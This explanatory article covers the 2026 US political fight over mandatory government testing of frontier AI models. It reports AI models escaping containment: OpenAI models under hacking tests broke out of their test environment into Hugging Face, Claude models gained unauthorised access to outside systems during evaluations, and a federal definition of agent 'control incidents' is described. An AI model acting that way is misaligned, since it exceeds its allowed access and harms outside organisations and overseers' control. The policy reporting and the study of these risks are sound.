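# The political fight over mandatory government testing of AI models

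## What mandatory testing means, and what the United States has now

Proposals for mandatory government testing of AI models would legally require companies that build the most capable AI systems to let government specialists examine them for dangerous abilities before release. No US federal law requires this. During 2026, Trump-aligned conservatives, AI safety organisations, consumer groups and members of both parties in Congress pressed for such a law. Parts of the AI industry fought it, other companies endorsed the idea with limits, and the White House settled on voluntary testing.

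Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. (Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, by cost, or by the developer's revenue.) The developer's staff have tested the model, and customers are waiting for it. At present, the developer decides whether government testers see the model before customers do. It can invite the testers in for a month or a week, or release the model and let them examine it when everyone else does.

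### From no testing to approval

There are several options between leaving AI testing to the developer and full government control. They differ mainly in whether the developer may refuse a test and whether a bad result can stop the model's release.

| Step | What it means | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | The developer examines its own model and owes the government nothing. | The developer |
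| Voluntary testing | Government testers examine the model if the developer agrees; refusal carries no legal penalty. | The developer |
| Mandatory testing | The developer must let government testers in. | The developer, unless the law adds blocking power or approval |
| Mandatory independent audit | The developer must let in an outside body that is neither the developer nor the government. | The developer, with the same exception |
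| Blocking power | Officials may stop or delay a particular model because of a danger found in it. | The government, case by case |
| Approval, also called licensing or preclearance | No model goes out until the government says yes. | The government, for every model |

An audit does not fit neatly on the scale because it changes who examines a model more than it changes how much power the government has. The power to block a release differs from an approval requirement more than it seems to, because officials must act to block a model, whereas they can hold up one that needs approval simply by delaying.

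Strictly, "mandatory testing" means only that developers must give testers access to their models, but politicians and campaigners use the phrase to cover much more. After President Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews in June 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said Congress should pass his bill to "make that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory", as Roll Call reported in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, called for a law requiring federal review of advanced models. In these remarks, neither man said what should happen to a model that does badly.

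Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has made a more specific proposal. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he introduced in November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. This comes close to requiring government approval, though Gottheimer calls it mandatory review. He rejects an audit as a substitute because he thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

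People use "mandatory testing" loosely, so the two sides can end up arguing about different policies. An objection to licensing does not apply to a proposal that would only require a developer to hand over its model for testing. And evidence that government testers find real dangers is not enough to show that officials should be able to stop a release.

### What testers look for, and what they need

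Officials focus most on whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. Testers want to know whether a model can find weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them, and how much human skill that still takes. For biological and chemical weapons, they test how much more someone could do with the model than with a library and a search engine. The government's civilian testing body lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples of "demonstrable risks" on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Gottheimer's bill adds radiological weapons.

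A model may also escape its developer's control without any human attacker, by acting outside the limits its operators have set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the definition of such a "control incident" that three federal agencies published in guidance in October 2026. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's rules on the task or on human oversight. Making an unauthorised payment would count, and so would contacting outsiders without permission. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system itself. If an attacker has tricked the agent with planted text, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so the case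 falls outside the definition.

Pre-release testing suits this last danger less well than the others. The agencies wrote their guidance chiefly for organisations that are training or evaluating agents, so the harm can occur before any release. It can also occur during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Testers who arrive in the last weeks before launch may still find a worrying tendency, but an accident may already have happened in the developer's own systems.

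Testers need more access than an ordinary customer has. A commercial model usually refuses to help with a weapon, so testers cannot see what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a government announcement of May 2026, states that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers also need time and, for some questions, a classified setting. Gottheimer would also have developers hand over information on training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. An unreleased model without safeguards is among the most valuable things a developer owns and among the most dangerous to lose, so any testing arrangement has to include government promises about secrecy and security.

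### CAISI's agreements with developers

The federal government once had a compulsory rule, though a weaker one than mandatory testing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report the results of their own safety tests to the government. They did not have to hand over the models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

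The testing body that grew out of Biden's order survived. The US AI Safety Institute was created as a result of that order and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, according to SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024). In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard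 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to give more attention to AI's commercial potential, but its staff would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported.

For most of that time, government testing was a subject for specialists. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The news alarmed both Silicon Valley and Washington, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links it to the White House's decision to reverse course and support some safety measures. Anthropic gave only the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing access to the Mythos line. No federal law required this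 restriction, and no federal testing rule would have stopped a less cautious developer from releasing the same model to everyone. Supporters of mandatory testing could now cite an actual model in their argument, while opponents could reply that the developer had found the danger itself and acted on it without a mandate.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first in order to beat China. CAISI had by then renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities. The agreements provide for evaluation before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part through a group called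 the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers therefore do hand over unreleased models, but outsiders can conclude little else, because NIST did not name the models, disclose the findings or say whether any developer had changed a release as a result.

Meta was the clearest example of the system being voluntary. In late June 2026 it was the only major American developer without an agreement, according to a New York Times report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April. Officials pressed the company by email, and it replied that it shared the administration's goal, was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

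In September 2026 Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still works through voluntary agreements. It is small and, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), has no permanent leader.

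### The June order, clause by clause

The central document of the present system is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of it does not concern testing. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen the defences of government computer systems, to get AI-based security tools to bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities, and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 4 prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

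Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing system. The three lead the work and must consult other officials, including those at NIST, the parent of CAISI.

Under clause (a), the agencies develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, along with a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other security and technology officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capability counts, a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition, and the government would have to examine it through CAISI's agreements. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the public has no definition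 of a covered model and that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch an error.

Under clause (b), a willing developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against theft or leaks by insiders. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

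The 30 days are a maximum, down from 90 in an unsigned draft, according to the IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. They are counted back from the developer's planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. Mythos went to selected partners and not to the public, so for a model like it, counting from public release would have given the testers no date. Section 3 does not require the developer to fix what the testers find, and it does not give officials the power to delay a release.

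The express bar is in clause (c), which provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only withholds a power that section 3 could be read as granting. It does not bind Congress, and a president can replace one executive order with another. The three requirements it lists are all forms of approval. They do not include a duty simply to give testers access, although section 3 does not create that duty either.

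The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), told clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. It advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If companies plan their launches around the framework, it will have some practical force even without a penalty.

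How much force the order has is hard to judge from outside. Its text is public, but the threshold is secret, and the framework that sets the working rules was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and Semafor expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only the participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

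### Outside the testing framework

A government directive from mid-June 2026 suggests that the system is not purely voluntary. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic cut off every user to be sure of complying, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. The directive did not forbid the models' release, but for a time its effect was close to that of a power to block it. The June order, issued within weeks of the directive, contains no power to suspend access and disclaims any licensing requirement.

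The other event was an agreement on audits, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary and reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of each company's board by 31 January 2027.

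## The conservative case for testing and government approval

Two weeks before Trump signed the June order, more than 60 of his supporters wrote to ask him for a much stricter one. Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement, organised the letter and sent it on 15 May 2026. It was national news by 18 May.

Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, the first account of the letter, reports that the signatories called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* adds that they asked Trump to impose this by executive order. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now host of the "War Room" podcast, signed the letter and told Axios that both testing and government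 approval were a must. Trump's supporters were now asking him to go much further than the Biden reporting rule he had revoked. As reported, the request did not specify which agency would run the tests or what a model would have to do to pass.

The signatories were individuals, although some coverage treated them as a coalition of organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), whose reporter obtained the letter, counts more than 60 people, and WCBM counts Bannon and 60 others. Around three dozen, more than half of the list, were church leaders. Regional activists from Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement made up much of the rest.

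The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names the better-known signatories. Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First, is a Tea Party veteran who helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The others include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI; Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group; Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC; and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for AI regulation for years. A listed affiliation does not show that the employer endorsed the text.

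### Nuclear materials and aircraft

The signatories argue mainly that the most powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, or soon will be able to. They say governments should therefore treat these systems as carefully as they treat other dangerous technologies: "Nuclear materials are strictly controlled. Aviation systems undergo rigorous certification." By May, Mythos had provided strong evidence for the claim about cyberattacks. For biological weapons and financial markets, the signatories' words "now, or soon" leave unclear how much these systems can already do and how much is a forecast.

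The comparison with aviation holds in several ways. Passengers cannot inspect an airliner, and a crash can kill people on the ground who never bought a ticket. The manufacturer also has a financial incentive to deliver on time. An outside authority therefore certifies each design before it carries the public, and few people consider that hostile to aviation. A hospital whose computers fail in an AI-assisted attack is in much the same position as the people on the ground. The comparison also supports requiring approval as well as testing, since an airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate.

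The comparison with aircraft certification fails because AI has no agreed safety standards. Aircraft certifiers work from written requirements, such as the load a wing must bear and the systems that must keep working when an engine fails. Testers can measure how often an AI model produces a working cyberattack, but there is no accepted figure above which a model is too dangerous to release, and the June order's secret threshold does not supply one. An airliner also has one main job, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses, and its users can connect it to new tools after testing ends.

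The lack of a pass mark weakens the case for approval more than the case for testing. Officials can still learn something about a model from a test without a pass mark, but an approval system without one leaves the release to an official's judgement. That official could approve every model, or hold one back for reasons unrelated to safety. Supporters can fairly answer that no one will develop good standards without examining real models first. That is a reason to start compulsory testing soon, but it does not justify requiring approval before the standards exist.

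Nuclear materials are a less apt comparison. Governments control them mainly by restricting who may hold them, which is feasible because the material is scarce and physical. A model is a computer file that a thief can copy. The nuclear comparison therefore suits rules on security and access, like Anthropic's own limits on Mythos, better than it suits an examination before release. It does support the letter in one respect, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, no authority can recall them, so any check has to come before publication.

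### Why people who dislike regulation want this one

"We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," the signatories wrote. They accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public. They also wrote that no private corporation should decide alone to deploy technology that could affect national security and stability (quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*).

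Conservatives usually object to regulation because it gives officials power over private citizens. Bannon's wing of the movement sees the largest AI companies as holding the same kind of power, with less accountability. Senator Josh Hawley told a ballroom of Trump supporters in Washington in 2025 that AI "threatens the common man's liberty" and, on its current course, entrenches people who are already the most powerful in the world. On this view, a check on the companies protects liberty. The letter also limits the check to "potentially dangerous" frontier systems and ties it to national security, which even small-government conservatives consider the federal government's job.

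Kremer also objects that the billionaires now building AI are the ones who removed Trump from their platforms and silenced dissent about COVID. She told NDTV that a ham sandwich from a street stall faces more regulation than AI does. She is right about examination before release, but the claim is loose as a description of the law, since general laws on fraud and product liability apply to AI companies too.

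Distrust of the companies is a good reason for somebody else to examine their models, but it does not settle who should. Officials at the NSA or CAISI are unelected too, although they answer to an elected president. A mandatory independent audit would end self-policing without giving the government a veto. Conservatives in particular ought to worry that an approval power Trump created would pass to his successors, and that a future administration could use it to favour models whose politics it liked. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called Humans First "a censorship power play" in March. The signatories could reduce that risk by limiting approval to specified dangers and letting developers appeal, but neither safeguard appears in the published accounts of the letter.

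Many free-market conservatives reject the exception. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes a split between Republicans closer to Ronald Reagan's pro-business outlook and a populist wing driven by resentment of the wealthy. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

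### American strength

The prevailing view in the White House in May was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, Axios reported, and even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. The signatories agreed that America should lead the world in AI innovation, but they counted protection from attack as part of national strength. They also complained that some companies had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values.

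Testing models before release does little to limit foreign sales, and Humans First later proposed measures better suited to that problem. Its "America First AI Policy" platform of October 2026 includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026).

The argument from strength makes a better case for testing when American developers are further ahead. While only they can build a model with a certain dangerous ability, testing their models covers most of the danger and gives defenders time to prepare. Once a Chinese developer can release a similar model without US government approval, an American approval rule holds back only the American version. The letter's supporters would then need to show that what testers learn is worth the delay.

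### Jobs, children and religion

Bannon had been warning his audience about job losses for more than a year before the letter. The populist right agrees less about who will lose work. The activist Charlie Kirk, quoted in Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025), expected manual workers to be spared and white-collar workers, who increasingly vote Democratic, to lose their jobs first. Hawley said the aim was to replace farmers, assembly-line workers and construction workers. Trump's team expects AI to create many new jobs.

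Whoever is right, security testing would not prevent job losses. A model that passes because it can't help terrorists may still be able to do an accountant's work, and a government that approved it would also be approving the loss of those jobs. Fear of unemployment helps explain why conservatives will join a campaign against AI companies, but it is a better argument for policies on work, taxes and welfare than for testing models before release.

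Conservatives also argue for AI regulation as a way to protect children. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said she took up the cause because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children, or helped adults to commit crimes or kill themselves. She called it a family-first agenda that needed no political gymnastics. Some Republicans came to support AI regulation through state legislation. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected in 2025 to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules because it would undo a measure her legislature had just passed to protect children.

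Most of the remedies conservatives propose for this harm concern finished products. In *AI Must Serve Human Flourishing*, an op-ed from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute first published in the Washington Examiner, Thayer (2026) calls for age verification and more openness in the applications children use most. He warns that AI could otherwise undermine parents' values and their children's relationships. A month of tests for hacking or weapons skills would not reveal that a child may come to depend on a chatbot over months of conversation.

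Some religious objections concern the whole purpose of the industry. Joe Allen, a former "War Room" editor who helped to start Humans First, objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond the limits of the human condition. He told Transformer that Christians should worry about it because it puts human invention above God's creation. A leading MAGA figure described the industry's work to Woolf as one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". If building a superhuman machine is blasphemous, it remains so even if the machine passes every safety test, so this objection logically leads to a ban.

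Other religious leaders are more hopeful about the technology. In May 2025 about a dozen prominent evangelicals, including Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump as the "AI President" and asked him to set up an advisory council. *Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership* (Parks, 2025) reports that they called themselves pro-science and welcomed advances that helped their ministries. They also feared "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control", as quoted in The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. Testing is relevant to that fear because examiners can look for signs that a model evades human control. But these leaders asked for a council to advise on ethical questions, which is a much weaker measure than requiring government approval.

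Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM that it was not yet clear which of the letter's many concerns would matter most to conservatives. The range of concerns helps recruit signers as different as pastors and security specialists. The case for testing, though, rests on the security dangers and on distrust of the companies, and the letter's other concerns add little to it.

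### Who founded and funds Humans First

Humans First began inside the AI safety movement. In January 2026, Oliver Zhang, managing director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated a group in California that became Humans First, according to Transformer. Jeremy Ornstein, an early organiser, told NBC News that the center, a San Francisco nonprofit that researches AI risks, had incubated Humans First and given it a start-up loan (NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*).

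The group launched in March as a nonpartisan movement. Kremer led its conservative side and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left-wing side. Steinhauser had recommended Kremer after the center's staff asked him who could lead the conservatives. In April the group announced that it would organise only conservatives, made Kremer its chair and began moving the left-wing half into a separate organisation. Allen, who had wanted to keep the two sides together, left the group. Several of the people the group then hired had worked for Trump's campaigns or his first administration.

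Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The funder grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. Transformer, which reported these figures, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. As of the summer, Humans First had not repaid its loan from the center. Kremer declined to say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other donors.

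Critics infer from this that Humans First is "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. Jordan Schachtel made the charge in March in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier that called the group a censorship vehicle that effective altruists had disguised for conservatives. Sacks shared the essay in a post with more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called it troubling. When Humans First dropped its left wing, Schachtel took the change as a confession. He wrote in The Dossier that the staff were in effect delivering a message that left-wing donors had drafted.

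In July, Schmad (2026) also reported in Fox News's *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists had helped with the group's protests against data centres. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a partisan commentary on those findings, called the group's conservative label a lie. The critics have their own interests. Musk owns an AI developer, and Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group on the other side of the fight.

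Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that she did not know him, and that he had not given to the center for several years. She said the group had already separated from the center when she joined. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner. The grants that Transformer lists stopped about two years before the group was founded, but the loan came from an organisation that Moskovitz's money had helped to build. Allen told NBC News that nobody had recruited him as a stooge, and the center said the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. On the protests, the group's spokesman Chris Barron told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that MAGA had always grown by winning over people from outside the party.

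The incorporation records and the loan show who started Humans First, but not that donors dictated the letter or that its signatories were insincere. Bannon and Allen were warning about AI well before January 2026, and Allen still thinks the safety movement exaggerates the risk of catastrophe, which he would be unlikely to say if he were speaking on its behalf.

Safety organisations deliberately courted the right. CBS News reported in 2025 that the Future of Life Institute had tried to appeal to Trump's movement by including Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck among the signatories of an earlier statement. According to an account on the Institute for Family Studies website, the Future of Life Institute then brought church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists together in New Orleans. It published their joint declaration in March 2026. These efforts are at least as consistent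 with an alliance between groups with different motives as with a front.

The charge weakens the letter as evidence of popular demand. Some 60 signatures collected by a group with borrowed start-up money cannot show what conservatives at large believe, and polls of Republican voters are a better guide. The signatories' loyalty to Trump also did not give the organisers a way into his administration. One source familiar with the administration told Axios in August that nobody in Humans First had any access or influence in the White House. By then, other groups were spending money to reach the same audience. In July Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

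## Safety organisations, consumer groups and the left: binding standards or a halt

Safety organisations, consumer groups and progressive politicians distrusted the AI companies' voluntary promises as much as Trump's populist supporters did, but disagreed among themselves about the remedy. Many wanted the government to set binding standards and require developers to submit to testing. Others thought testing was too weak a response to the danger they expected, and wanted to halt the most advanced AI work.

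### Government contracts as leverage

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Trump on 11 May 2026, four days before Humans First did. The press had reported that the White House was considering an order on vetting models, and Carson wanted to shape it. The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed a security review of the largest developers' models before release.

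The review would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, or that earned $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliates would count together so that a company could not avoid review by splitting itself up. Carson preferred a rule based on the developer because a model's abilities depend partly on the software and tools around it, and a threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date. His thresholds would exempt small companies, including any that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

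Carson asked for tests covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He suggested that reviewers also consider whether a model could copy itself, deceive its overseers or automate AI research inside the company. The June order, which came three weeks later, covered only hacking.

Carson proposed to enforce the review immediately by limiting federal contracts to developers that had completed the evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". The president already directs the agencies that buy software, so he could impose much of this by order, without Congress. Developers that wanted to sell to the Pentagon would then have a commercial reason to accept testing.

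Testing is still voluntary under this condition, but a developer that refuses it loses federal sales. That gives the government leverage only over developers that want its business. A company that earns nearly all its money from consumers and private firms could give up government sales and release an untested model to everyone else. The threat is also weaker when the government needs the product. If the best model for finding flaws in military software had no greenlight, refusing to buy it would hurt the agencies too. The next president could also drop the condition.

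Carson proposed two further measures for developers that do not depend on federal contracts. He wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make developers report on cyber and weapons risks. He also asked Congress to create a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties and refer wilful violations for prosecution.

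It is less clear who would have given approval. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that the group wanted CAISI to lead the development of the requirements. Carson was more cautious, saying that CAISI would help develop test methods and benchmarks, and would have "at a minimum, a technical-advisory role" until Congress created a dedicated agency.

He also proposed safeguards against political misuse of the review. Reviewers would have to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. The government would publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details, and Congress's auditors could inspect the process.

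Carson called checks before release "necessary but insufficient". He wanted developers to report serious incidents whether or not they had released the model involved, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos in April even though Anthropic had kept it from the public.

### Three letters in seven weeks

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, 15 people wrote to Trump asking him to investigate, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published their letter. They credited OpenAI with reporting the breach diligently, but wanted independent auditors to help establish how it had happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting were adequate. The findings could then support executive action on testing before release and on overseeing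 the release of dangerous models. They did not ask for a new law.

Carson led the letter with Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had also signed the Humans First letter. Other signatories included staff of the Future of Life Institute and of the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The same day, MeriTalk reported, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations.

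In the second letter, on 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the unpublished framework for voluntary testing. The letter was also published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The organisations accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but said that the public should know the framework's standards and how it worked. Secrecy about testing had already come up in June, when Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Sen. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

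They argued that officials with first access to a model could end up restricting access for everyone else. They also said that rules only the largest companies had seen would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress could not build on a framework it had not read.

Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed the call for release alongside the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. These signatures are not evidence of support for mandatory testing, since an organisation that opposes it can still want to read the government's rules.

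The demands were much firmer in a third letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), sent a week later on 16 September. In it, 20 organisations and five individuals gave the Senate's leaders their minimum terms as senators worked on an AI bill. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding, enforceable safety standards. Independent evaluators would have to examine advanced models before companies deployed them, even internally. Federal law would set minimum standards, and states could add stricter rules.

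Americans for Prosperity and R Street did not sign this time. The Institute for Family Studies, whose Michael Toscano had signed the Humans First letter, signed alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Common Cause and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Humans First signed none of the three letters. The left and right could agree on disclosure fairly easily, but support on the right for binding rules came more from social conservatives and safety campaigners than from free-market groups.

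The groups' demands hardened partly because of whom they were addressing, since a president can order an investigation but only Congress can pass a law. Carson had already asked for penalties and an enforcement office in May. By September many more organisations were willing to demand a legal duty, citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers.

Carson had proposed a greenlight, at least for government contractors. The September terms are less definite on this point, because the signatories asked for enforceable standards and compulsory audits without saying who would stop a model that failed.

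### Reviews that cannot stop a release

In June, the day after Trump signed his executive order, Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre welcomed it but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). He wanted mandatory review of the most powerful systems before deployment, with authority for the government to block any that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

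Before the order existed, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Under one plan then in the press, intelligence and security officials would examine new models but might not be able to block their release. Hatheway also objected to letting industry executives help design the review. Drug companies, by comparison, must run clinical trials under rules that the Food and Drug Administration sets.

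Hatheway was also concerned about where independent testers would come from. She wrote that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and publishes its findings, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. Hatheway proposed a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits that would have their own computers and stable funding, test models before and after deployment, and publish the results.

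This would help with independence, but an institute that can only publish has no more power than CAISI to stop a release. To meet her first objection, Congress would also have to give an official the authority to act on the institutes' findings.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to go much further. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

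Sanders and Casar begin their case for banning artificial superintelligence with the companies' own admissions. In Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said industry leaders acknowledge that they do not fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control, so letting them make it more powerful is irresponsible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they would stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, but the sponsors judged that none had taken meaningful steps to honour that commitment. Casar complained that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck, a line similar to Amy Kremer's about the ham sandwich.

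On this view, a test shortly before release comes too late. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Sanders fears that a system smarter than people could act outside human control. If he is right, developers could lose control of it before any examiner had finished testing it.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first defined this as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the day they introduced the bill, they were describing the first part more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to the release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

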